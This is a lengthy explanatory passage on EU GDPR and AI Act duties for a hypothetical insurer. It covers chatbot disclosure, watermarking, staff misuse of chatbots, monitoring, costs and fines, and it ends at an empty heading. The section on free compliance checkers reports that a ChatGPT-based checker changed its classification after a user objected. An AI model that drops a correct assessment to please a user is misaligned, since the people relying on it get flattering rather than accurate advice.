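The notice that a chatbot is AI has to appear by the start of the conversation. Calling the bot an "assistant" or saying that services on the website use AI is too vague, and a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough. "You are chatting with an AI system, not a person" would be enough.

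One prominent notice is enough in most settings, but the Commission lists insurance, health advice and complaints handling among those where reminders are likely to be necessary. A good time for a reminder is when a customer starts a claim or mentions an illness. The bot must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

If the supplier is the provider, it has the duty to tell people that AI is used, but the insurer's web designers can still shrink the notice or cover it with a logo. The insurer should therefore check the page as customers see it, on both phones and desktops.

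*The blog article.* Article 50(4) covers text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as public safety or the environment. Advice on protecting a house from floods probably qualifies. A description of the insurer's home insurance policy normally does not, unless it makes claims about matters such as health or consumer safety.

The insurer can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility. According to the European Commission, review means that someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance and at least checks the facts. Correcting the spelling is not enough. The exception no longer applies if the marketing department has the assistant rewrite the article after the editor has approved it. The insurer must also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them. It would be sensible to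 record who checked which version, and when.

The exception covers only text. If the article includes a realistic AI-generated picture of a flooded street, that picture may be a deep fake, which needs a label even if the editor has approved it. The Commission counts images of things that could plausibly exist, so the picture can be a deep fake even if the street is invented.

*The training video.* A deep fake is AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A deep fake does not have to be public. One of the European Commission's examples is a synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees, which is very similar to a training video in which a cloned head of claims explains a new procedure. The lighter rules for evidently artistic or fictional works do not apply, because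 the video's purpose is to inform.

Staff must be able to see or hear the label without special tools. If they can jump straight to a chapter of a video, a label at the beginning is not enough. If a production company decided on its own to use AI, it would be the deployer, but it could hardly clone a manager's voice without the insurer's involvement. Videos generated before 2 August 2026 need no label.

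Even with the label, the insurer needs a legal basis under the GDPR to clone the manager's voice, because the voice belongs to an identifiable person. It must also respect national law on personality rights. Consent is not a suitable basis for most processing at work, but it could be here if the manager can refuse without any disadvantage and a colleague can narrate instead.

### Machine-readable marking

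Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, and to provide a way to detect it. The grace period for older systems, which the law firm Steptoe also describes, ended on 2 December 2026 and never applied to the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot.

The final version of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, describes how providers can mark such content. Images, audio, video and text in files that can hold metadata get both a digitally signed metadata entry and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark.

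A text watermark works through the choice of words. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into favoured and other tokens before each new token, and the model leans slightly towards the favoured ones. A detector with the key counts the favoured tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is favoured each time. Ordinary text of T tokens then contains about T/2 favoured ones, and for an actual count s the detector calculates

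z = (s − T/2) / √(T/4).

Watermarks are harder to detect reliably in short texts. If 130 of the 200 tokens in a letter are favoured ones, z is about 4.2, which unmarked text would reach by chance less than once in 50,000 times. If 26 of the 40 tokens in a note are favoured, the share is the same but z is only 1.9, and about one unmarked note in 25 would have at least as many. The Code exempts very short text and requires a watermark in plain text above 200 tokens, while accepting that it may be less reliable than in very long text.

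Unlike metadata, this kind of watermark survives printing, but each sentence the clerk rewrites weakens it. The baker probably could not check her letter anyway, because the Code lets providers restrict detection for plain text to verified experts. The European Commission also says that marking should not involve information about who created the content, so the watermark must not identify the clerk.

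An insurer has no marking duty if it buys its drafting assistant, but it does if it becomes the tool's provider by running an open model on its own servers. Spelling corrections and translations are exempt, but summaries and substantial rewriting are not. Strictly technical output that stays inside a company is also exempt, but this exemption does not cover letters to customers. The insurer may rely on a watermark built by the model's developer or another firm, but it must be able to show that the solution complies. This adds to the burden of running a model in-house, so the insurer should ask about marking before choosing a model.

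### Signing the code

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, which covers labels. The European Commission's list (2026) includes Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral as providers, and a Hungarian insurer as a deployer. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code. Organisations that have not signed must show by other means that they comply, and the European Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's.

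An insurer with one training video and a reviewed blog would gain little from signing the Code. It can use the Code's label design without signing, including the optional EU icon, which the European Commission offers in three variants. According to Slaughter and May, deployers that sign must use this icon or an equivalent.

### Notices about high-risk systems

Under Article 26(7) of the AI Act, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system on those workers. This rule would cover a tool that rated clerks by how fast they write letters. Consulting a works council is a separate duty under national law. The CV tool evaluates applicants, so Article 26(7) applies to it only when existing employees apply for a post.

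Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require the insurer to tell job applicants about the CV tool and, if the summary tool is high-risk, to tell life insurance applicants about the summaries. This applies even if a person makes the final decision. Under Recital 93, the notice should also state the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation.

The European Commission accepts that a company can combine this notice with one under Article 50. The insurer can also put it next to the privacy information on the application form: "Software scores your CV against the job advertisement. A recruiter reads every application and decides. You can ask us what part the score played." The second sentence must be true. The insurer has little reason to wait until December 2027, since the GDPR already requires it to tell applicants about the scoring.

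### Whether notices inform anyone

A GDPR privacy notice lets people follow what happens to their data and use their rights, while Article 50 of the AI Act is meant to prevent deception and help people judge how far to trust what they read or hear. The European Commission therefore treats the duties as separate, so telling a customer that she is talking to a machine does not replace telling her who receives her data.

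Critics object that another notice informs nobody, and evidence supports them on long privacy notices. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

A short notice at the right moment is harder to miss, but it can also reduce sales. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient staff, but telling customers about the chatbot before the conversation cut purchases by about 80%. Attitudes may have changed since 2019, but the result shows why a company might be tempted to hide the notice.

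Labels on content have weaker and less predictable effects. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label made readers trust headlines less, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Readers assumed no human had been involved. This supports the exception for reviewed articles, since a label on the flood article could mislead readers about the editor's work. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested labels that named an AI or a human expert as the author of a policy message, in an experiment with about 1,600 Americans. More than nine in ten believed the label, but the message persuaded them just as much either way, so believing a label evidently does not make people check the content.

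The European Commission acknowledges the risk of "banner blindness" and asks for disclosures proportionate to the context. The insurer should therefore put its notices where people can act on them. The chatbot's first message should include a button to reach an employee, and the notice to job applicants should say whom to ask for an explanation.

The long privacy notice is still useful even if few customers read it, because it commits the insurer to an account of how it uses personal data that others can check, as the complainants in EDPS v SRB did.

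## Staff use, training and unapproved tools

A clerk who pastes the baker's claim file into a private chatbot account can undo most of the insurer's preparation. The insurer normally remains the controller for that disclosure. In *juris* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a company cannot escape a claim for damages merely by pointing out that someone working under its authority ignored its instructions. A written ban therefore does little to protect the insurer unless staff follow it.

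### How many employees use unapproved tools

Independent figures on staff use of unapproved AI tools are scarce. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, about 15% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI for work in 2025, but this figure does not separate approved tools from unapproved ones. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted breaking their employer's policies with it, for example by uploading company information to public tools. The researchers worked with KPMG, which sells advice on AI.

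Most other estimates of unapproved AI use come from companies with a product to sell, and they range from about a quarter to three-quarters of workers. 1Password, which sells software for managing logins, found in 2025 that 27% of 5,200 knowledge workers had used unapproved AI tools, according to Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*. The security news site Cybernews, which also recommends security products, found 59% among 1,003 employed Americans, as MarketingProfs reports. The career platform Resume Now found 76% in May 2026, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*, but it counted any tool that employees had found for themselves, which an employer may well tolerate.

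The most useful survey for the insurer is by Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services. It covered 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, including France and Germany, in December 2025 and January 2026, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control. The same share of the insurer's staff would be roughly 80 to 130 people, though Lenovo surveyed only organisations with at least 1,000 workers.

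There is less evidence on what staff enter into unapproved tools. In the Cybernews survey, three-quarters of those using such tools said they had shared possibly sensitive information. *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (SecurityBrief UK, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 employees in the UK and the US by BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft. A third said they had shared research or datasets, and 27% said they had shared employee data. Both surveys rely on respondents' own judgement of what they shared, and some may not recognise personal data.

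In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about the unapproved use and supported it. An insurer whose team leaders encourage a tool can hardly argue that staff used it outside the company's authority.

### Breaches that began with a prompt

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported in *Caution* (2024) that an employee of a general practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot against the practice's rules. It also reported that someone at a telecommunications company had entered a file containing customers' addresses into a chatbot.

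A larger case followed at the municipality of Eindhoven, which *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts from Dutch press reports. The council sampled its outgoing data traffic and found that staff had uploaded documents to public AI websites. The documents included CVs, internal reports and files on young people receiving care. The council notified the authority on 23 October 2025 and banned public AI sites the same day, but it could not determine how much had been uploaded. In June 2026 the broadcaster NOS reported that staff had uploaded more than 1,000 documents in one month. OpenAI had not confirmed that it had deleted them.

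The clearest numbers come from Denmark, where the data protection authority received at least 77 notifications of this kind from public employers between early 2024 and October 2026, according to B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026). Of these, 49 came in 2026, against 28 in the two years before. Staff had shared names, national identity numbers and health data, and one employee of an after-school club had uploaded photographs of the children to get funny football pictures. Some of the increase may reflect employers getting better at noticing. The Dutch authority's annual figures don't help answer this question because they have no category for chatbots. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken* (2026) counts 39,407 breaches in 2025, about 25,000 of them involving letters.

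Most of the organisations that notified the Danish authority, Datatilsynet, already had internal guidelines. Its *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) concludes that guidelines alone are often not enough. The authority wants organisations that handle a lot of personal data to add technical measures where possible, and to check that these work, for example by logging staff use of AI and taking samples.

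### When to notify within 72 hours

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, unauthorised disclosure of personal data. For chatbots, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats entering personal data as a data breach if the employee broke the employer's rules by doing so. If the employer's policy allowed it, there is no data breach, but the use is often still unlawful.

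A company has 72 hours, including weekends, to notify the authority after becoming aware of a breach. The EDPB considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The company need not notify the authority if a risk to people is unlikely, but if the risk is high, Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected as well. It must record every breach internally, including those it does not have to report.

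| What a clerk enters | Where | Notify the authority? |
|---|---|---|
| A question with no claimant details | Private account | No, because it discloses nothing about a claimant |
| A customer's name and a question about a cracked windscreen | Private account | Perhaps not, if the clerk deletes the chat and the supplier does not train on it; record it |
| The baker's full file, including her son's asthma | Private account | Yes, and the insurer should probably tell the family |
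| The same file | Contracted assistant, against an internal rule | Usually not, because the supplier may receive claim files; check who could see the answer |

The clerk should save a copy of the chat before deleting it, because the insurer cannot judge the risk without knowing what the clerk entered. *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) lists preserving evidence among the steps to take. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*, recommends adding AI examples to breach policies and training. This is sensible, since few people would think of a pasted letter as a data breach.

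### The duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act has required staff training of some kind since February 2025, whatever the risk level of the tool. The AI Omnibus softened it. The new text, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, differs from the old one as follows:

| | Until 26 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
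| Level required | "Sufficient", without a definition | No specific level guaranteed for any individual |
| What the measures must take into account | Staff's knowledge, experience and training, the context, and the people affected | The same |
| Official help | None in the article | The Commission must publish practical examples, and the European AI Board must adopt recommendations |

In recital 8, the European Parliament and Council explain that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular. The old text also asked only for best efforts, so the change is smaller than some headlines suggested. An insurer that did nothing would still breach Article 4 and would struggle to comply with Article 32(4) of the GDPR, which requires it to ensure that staff handle personal data only on its instructions.

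*Responsible AI in Business* advises basic awareness for everyone who uses AI functions and deeper training for riskier roles. For the insurer, that could look like this:

| Group | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with access to the assistant | Which account to use, what to keep out, whom to tell after a mistake | One hour, using an invented claim file |
| Claims clerks | Limiting a search to one claim, checking drafts against the sources | A further hour in the team |
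| Recruiters and life underwriters | What scores and summaries leave out, judging a file before seeing the score | Half a day with planted errors, repeated after major model changes |
| Administrators | Web search, model settings, logs and access rights | A quarterly review of new features |

Article 4 does not require certificates. A dated list of participants and a copy of the exercises would show what the insurer did.

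### What works councils can stop

In many EU countries, an employer must involve elected staff representatives before introducing generative AI tools. In Germany and France, for example, this duty depends heavily on how the tool is set up.

In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's request to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employer had published guidelines for using it, and employees used it in a browser with their own private accounts. The works council relied on section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, which gives it a say over rules of conduct at work and over technical devices that monitor employees. The court held that the guidelines concerned how people did their work, which the employer may decide alone. It also held that the monitoring rule did not apply, because the employer had no access to the accounts and could not see what anyone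 typed.

The ruling came in summary proceedings, and other courts do not have to follow it. It also makes it easier for employers to let staff use private accounts, the arrangement that data protection authorities like least. A business account usually lets an administrator see who used the tool and often what they wrote. Under the Federal Labour Court's case law, a device falls under section 87 if it is objectively capable of monitoring staff, whatever the employer intends. A German insurer that moves its staff from private accounts to a properly contracted assistant will therefore probably need a works agreement first.

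French law requires an employer with at least 50 employees to consult the works council before introducing new technologies. In February 2025 the court in Nanterre suspended a company's pilot of AI tools until the consultation was complete. Employees were already using the tools, so the court treated the pilot as a first deployment. In July 2025 a judge in Créteil also sided with staff representatives and held that introducing the technology was enough to require consultation, without proof of a major effect on working conditions. A works council can delay a tool but cannot veto it, because its opinion does not bind the employer. The insurer should start consulting before its first trial.

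Employers with a works agreement must still comply with the GDPR. In *K GmbH* (2024), a case about a German employer's move to the personnel software Workday, the Court of Justice held that such agreements must respect the GDPR's general principles, legal bases and rules on sensitive data. National courts can fully review whether they do.

### Reading employees' prompts

An employer that logs and samples staff use, as the Danish authority recommends, processes its employees' personal data for a new purpose. It needs a separate legal basis for this, normally legitimate interest, and has to mention the monitoring in the staff privacy notice. It also needs a DPIA, because the monitoring is systematic and employees count as vulnerable people. A prompt can reveal a good deal about the employee who wrote it, for example if they asked how to word a sick note or a complaint about a manager.

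The European Court of Human Rights set limits on monitoring staff in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), in which an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account. The court found a violation partly because the national courts had not examined whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring went, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

The insurer can start with methods that don't require anyone to read prompts. Network records show which AI sites staff visit and how much they upload, which is how Eindhoven found its problem. Software can warn a clerk who is about to paste a policy number or a medical report, without telling anyone else. After that, a data protection specialist can check a random sample of 150 prompts a month with the users' names removed. If 2% of prompts contain forbidden data, a sample of that size has about a 95% chance of including at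 least one. The specialist should look at a named person's prompts only on a concrete suspicion, and with the works council's agreement where the law requires it.

Line managers should have no access, because a security log that feeds into appraisals would be hard to defend under the GDPR.

### Bans, alternatives and a workable rule

Many employers respond to a breach with a ban, as Eindhoven did. The Danish cases are the best evidence that a written ban alone does not work, because most of the organisations had one. Some staff had used tools that their employer approved for general use but not for personal data. That restriction is hard to follow in a job that consists mainly of letters about people.

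Surveys suggest that staff also turn to unapproved tools when they have no suitable approved one. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents to BlackFog's survey thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if there was no approved option. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* attributes unapproved use to approved tools that fall short of what employees need. These findings are correlations and stated opinions, mostly from vendors, and do not show that buying an approved tool reduces leaks. Nor does an approved tool end unapproved use, since 93% of the executives and senior managers in the Cybernews survey used unapproved tools.

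Blocking public AI sites on work computers is stronger than a written ban, but it can push staff to use their own phones, where the insurer can't see what they do. In its 2026 report on breaches, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that employers who ban USB sticks must explain the risks and offer safe alternatives, and the same reasoning applies to chatbots. The Danish municipality of Kerteminde allowed only one AI tool on its computers and banned staff from entering personal data into it. Datatilsynet closed its investigation without further action, but reminded the municipality that instructions and bans are generally not enough.

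For the insurer, the best combination is probably a contracted assistant that staff may use on real claims, a block on other AI sites, and a rule short enough to remember:

- *Tools.* Use the drafting assistant with your work account. Do not use private accounts for work, even for a quick question.
- *Data.* Enter only what the task needs, from the claim you have open. Keep medical reports and personnel files out, unless your team has a tool approved for them.
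- *People.* Do not use the assistant to rate applicants or colleagues, or to guess anyone's mood.
- *Checks.* Compare names, dates, amounts and policy terms with the source before you send anything. You are responsible for the letter.
- *Help.* Ask the named contact in your department if you are unsure. If you paste the wrong thing, say so the same day.

Management needs to promise not to discipline employees for mistakes they report promptly. An employee who fears a warning will delete the chat and keep quiet, and the insurer may then learn of the breach only when a customer complains.

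## Costs and enforcement

Assessments, notices, training and monthly prompt samples take staff time at the insurer, and a mistake can lead to a fine. Business groups say the two laws cost European firms too much, while digital rights groups want authorities to enforce them better. Most published cost figures are opinions or forecasts, and few come from measuring what firms did or spent.

### What companies say in surveys

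The broadest survey, by Eurostat, covers enterprises with at least 10 employees. *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 20% of them used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023. The share was highest in Denmark, at 42%, and was 16.4% in Italy.

Eurostat also asks why firms that have considered AI do not use it. These firms made up 11.1% of enterprises in 2025, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, a summary by the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI). Firms could give several reasons. The last column of the table multiplies the share of these firms that gave each reason by 11.1% to show the share of all enterprises.

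| Reason for not using AI | Firms that had considered AI | All enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.31% | 7.8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.61% | 6.0% |
| Concerns about data protection and privacy | 52.72% | 5.9% |
| AI is not useful for the firm | 17.79% | 2.0% |

News reports usually quote the higher figures. Euronews (2026), for instance, lists privacy concerns and legal uncertainty among the main barriers for European businesses. That is true of firms that had considered AI and decided against it, but about 69% of enterprises neither used AI nor had considered it. The law may have deterred some of them, but Eurostat did not ask them about barriers, nor did it ask firms that adopted AI despite legal worries. It also left out the financial sector, so the insurer would not have been in the sample.

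A firm that ticks "unclear legal consequences" as a reason could mean the AI Act, liability for damage, or copyright. Its answer also doesn't show what complying would cost.

National surveys give a similar picture. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, campaigns for lighter rules and surveys companies by phone. In Bitkom (2025), 88% of 603 firms named data protection as an obstacle to digitalisation, more than named any other obstacle. The question covered digitalisation in general, not only AI. For its later study of data protection, Bitkom (2026) interviewed managers and the people responsible for IT, law, compliance and data protection at 603 firms with at least 20 employees. It summarises their answers by saying that the effort is high and still growing. These people know the work well, but they rated the effort and did not estimate hours.

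A company survey by the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), Germany's regulator for telecoms and energy networks, found a different order of challenges in using AI: lack of time, a shortage of skilled staff and legal uncertainty. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* reports an OECD study in which half of small and medium-sized firms called a skills shortage their main barrier.

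German firms have adopted AI quickly despite legal worries. In March 2026, Bitkom (2026) reported that 41% of firms with at least 20 employees used it, up from 17% a year earlier. *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026), a table from the German statistics office Destatis, gives 37% for firms with at least 10 employees and 73% for those with 250 or more. The GDPR applied in full throughout that period, and surveys of this kind cannot establish whether adoption would have been faster without it.

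Firms' stated fears can still reflect real costs, because a firm that misunderstands the law may give up a useful tool that the law allows. Explaining the law would address this problem, but a firm that understands its duties and finds them too expensive needs fewer duties. The surveys do not distinguish between these two problems.

### The Commission's savings estimate

The European Commission estimated that its omnibus package of November 2025 would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The figure covers the whole package, which also changes the rules on cookies and on reporting cyber incidents, so it does not show what firms would save on AI. The EU has about 33 million businesses, so the average saving would be at most roughly €150 each over the period, although firms that handle a lot of data would presumably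 get most of the savings.

The Commission normally estimates administrative costs with the Standard Cost Model:

cost per year = hours per task × hourly labour cost × number of firms × times per year.

Officials have to assume or sample each of these values, and errors in them compound. If a task takes half as long as assumed and only half as many firms carry it out, the saving shrinks by three-quarters. The model also leaves out losses to individuals. If a company no longer has to answer some access requests, the model includes the hours it saves but not a rejected applicant's lost chance to find out why she was rejected.

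The Commission's €5 billion forecast is for the two proposals as it first made them, and legislators have since changed both. Parliament insisted on fixed dates for the high-risk duties, which the Commission had wanted to tie to the availability of standards. The member states have rewritten parts of the Data Omnibus, which is not yet law.

### What the GDPR did to firms

Economists have come closer to measuring costs. They compare firms that the GDPR covers with similar firms elsewhere, before and after it took effect in May 2018. The estimated effect is

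(EU after − EU before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before),

which removes trends that both groups share, such as falling prices for computing.

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng used seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare EU firms with similar US firms. Relative to the US firms, EU firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%. They calculated that the GDPR had the same effect on firms as a 20% rise in the cost of data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. The GDPR caused about a third of apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half. They consider the missing new apps the greater loss, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed.

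These studies measure what firms did, so they are stronger evidence than surveys. They show that the GDPR had costs, which can be large for businesses that depend on personal data. But the law is partly intended to make firms store less data, so the 26% drop includes data they should never have kept. The studies also do not put a value on the privacy that people gained.

The results also do not apply directly to the insurer. The studies cover the GDPR's early years, before companies used generative AI widely, and none concerns the AI Act. An app developer that loses advertising income is in a different position from an insurer that has to document a drafting assistant.

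### What compliance tools can save

Software firms and researchers offer tools to make the AI Act cheaper to follow. In a study by Paul and Nandy, automatic checks of two systems matched a manual audit. For the larger system, a chatbot used for regulated advice, the manual audit took 72 hours and the automated one took 18. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the problems the software flagged.

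The saving of 54 hours would be worth €5,400 at an assumed €100 an hour. This does not subtract the time needed to write the checks and choose their thresholds, which a company could spread over several systems and repeated audits. The checks do not cover quality management, the conformity assessment procedure or registration. Because the provider is responsible for most of the duties they do cover, an insurer that buys its tools would benefit only if the supplier passed on the saving.

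Free online checkers do much less. In September 2025, Tao and colleagues chose their 12 checkers from the 45 they had found. Ten covered the banned practices and the high-risk classification, but only four or five covered each of the detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as data governance and human oversight. Only five covered the deployer's duties in Article 26, the part the insurer needs.

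The researchers also found that, on average, 65% of the sentences in a checker's report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 did not tell the user what to do. None of the checkers tested whether the user's answers made sense. One checker, built on ChatGPT, classified a system as banned when running on one model, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when running on a newer one. In another conversation, the checker changed its answer because the user had objected.

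This is good evidence that a checker's report does not prove compliance. The researchers did not set a correct answer for each output, so they did not test whether every answer was legally right. They also did not measure time or money saved. Anyone who uses a checker now should also make sure it covers the July 2026 changes. Some checkers require registration, and the insurer should not type a detailed description of an internal system into an unknown website, because that information is confidential.

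For a deployer, the main cost may be staff training. If all 400 employees take the one-hour course on the drafting assistant, the training will use 400 hours, more than five times as long as the 72-hour audit. The insurer could record the hours it spends on each tool and mark the tasks it should have done anyway, such as correcting access rights on the shared drives. After a year, it would have a better estimate of its own costs than any survey could provide.

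### Whether the duties or the uncertainty cost more

DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce, argues in a position paper that complex and partly contradictory rules, such as those in the AI Act and the GDPR, make it harder for firms to introduce AI. It wants the state to reduce documentation duties. The rules on bias testing support its complaint, because the insurer has to meet the conditions of both laws to test its CV tool for ethnic bias.

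Others argue that firms suffer more from not knowing what the duties require than from the duties themselves. In recital 2 of the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council blame delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities for a heavier burden than expected. They moved the dates but kept most of the high-risk duties. European Digital Rights (2026), a network of civil rights organisations, wants simplification to mean better enforcement, support for regulators and clearer obligations, without changing the substance of the GDPR.

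Some business groups also complain about uncertainty. In June 2026, *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, a comment by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, criticised the member states' then-current draft of the Data Omnibus because it would leave firms uncertain and more dependent on non-binding guidance. A clearer law would meet that objection even if it were just as strict.

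The evidence favours a different explanation of costs for each law. Uncertainty alone cannot explain the costs of the GDPR. Companies have had the law since 2018, along with many guidelines and judgments, yet German firms still report rising effort, and economists have measured changes in what firms do with data. The AI Act's high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment have not started, so nobody can yet have measured what they cost in normal operation. Firms have so far spent money preparing for rules whose standards and guidelines were unfinished, which fits the legislators' own diagnosis well.

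### Maximum fines

Both laws cap their highest fines at a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover, normally whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the AI Act uses the lower of the two. The AI Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, except for fines on banned practices. The GDPR has no equivalent rule for smaller companies.

If the insurer has an annual turnover of €140 million and belongs to no larger group, it would count as a small mid-cap, because it has fewer than 750 employees and its turnover is below €150 million.

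| Breach | General limit | Limit for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: principles, legal basis, people's rights, transfers abroad | €20 million or 4% | €20 million |
| GDPR: processor contracts, security, DPIAs, breach notification | €10 million or 2% | €10 million |
| AI Act: banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €35 million |
| AI Act: most duties of providers and deployers, disclosure | €15 million or 3% | €4.2 million |
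| AI Act: incorrect information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €1.4 million |

The insurer faces a higher maximum fine for using applicants' data without a legal basis than for neglecting its duties as the deployer of a high-risk CV tool. Breaking the ban on inferring emotions at work carries the highest maximum fine.

Article 99(4) of the AI Act, which caps fines at €15 million or 3%, does not list the duty to support AI literacy or to carry out a FRIA. Each member state sets its own penalties for those duties. The AI Omnibus added to Article 99(4) the supplier's duty to help a company that has become the provider of a high-risk system, so a supplier that refuses to hand over the documentation it owes now risks a fine.

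Actual fines are usually far below these limits. Authorities have to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and what the company did to limit the harm. The Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that they can fine a company under the GDPR only if it acted intentionally or negligently. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon because the authority had not properly assessed fault and proportionality, although the court largely upheld the findings of infringement. The insurer therefore has a reason to date and file its assessments, since they are the best evidence that it took care.

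### Which authority supervises what

The national data protection authority supervises all five of the insurer's tools under the GDPR. Under the AI Act, the responsible authority depends on the tool and on who built it.

| Tool | Authority for the insurer under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Drafting assistant, meeting transcriber, website chatbot | National market surveillance authority |
| CV tool | National market surveillance authority |
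| Life insurance summaries, if high-risk | Normally the national financial supervisor |

The financial supervisor oversees the life insurance tool because the insurer uses it directly in providing a financial service. Recruiting staff is not a financial service, so a different authority could oversee the insurer's recruitment tool, which is also high-risk.

The supplier may have yet another supervisor. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also makes the underlying model and, since July 2026, systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. It would supervise an office assistant that Google builds on its own Gemini model. If a software firm builds its assistant on an unrelated company's model, a national authority supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises only the model. Exceptions apply to regulated products, critical infrastructure,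 law enforcement, the courts and certain systems that financial institutions provide.

The AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company complies. It can also accept binding commitments and close the case. If a national authority asks the AI Office to examine a supplier, the Office has four months to say whether it will act. An insurer whose national authority suspects a fault in the supplier's product may have to wait for that decision, while remaining responsible in its own country for how it uses the product.

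Equality bodies can also obtain a company's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work. A rejected applicant who complains to such a body could prompt a request for the CV tool's records.

Authorities can still bring only some kinds of cases under the AI Act. They have been able to penalise banned practices since August 2025 and breaches of the disclosure rules since August 2026, when the Commission also gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Until 2 December 2027, no authority can fine an employer for breaching Article 26 in its use of a CV tool.

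### Whether one act can lead to two fines

If a team leader at an insurer switches on a feature that rates clerks' moods from their voices, this breaches the ban in Article 5 of the AI Act. The insurer would also struggle to find a legal basis for it under the GDPR, so two authorities could open proceedings over the same recordings.

Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits punishing someone twice for the same offence (*ne bis in idem*). This applies to administrative fines if they are severe enough to count as criminal in nature. The offence is the same if the facts are the same, even if the second authority cites a different law.

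The rule against punishing the same conduct twice has exceptions. In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice accepted that a competition authority could fine a Belgian postal company after the postal regulator had already pursued it over the same facts. Clear rules must make it foreseeable that both authorities could act, the authorities must coordinate and act close together in time, and the total penalty must match the seriousness of the conduct. The postal rules and competition law also pursued different aims, as the GDPR and the AI Act do at least in part.

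Two fines for the mood feature are therefore possible, but the second authority would have to take the first fine into account. Article 99(7) of the AI Act requires this for fines under other laws that result from the same conduct. The 2026 amending law has a similar coordination rule for large online platforms, where the AI Act overlaps with the Digital Services Act, but none for the GDPR, so the insurer should tell each authority about the other's proceedings.

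The protection against being punished twice does not apply if the facts differ. For example, an insurer that hides the notice on its chatbot and also lets the supplier train on customers' diagnoses has committed two separate acts, and each authority can fine the one it oversees in full.

### The Italian fine on OpenAI

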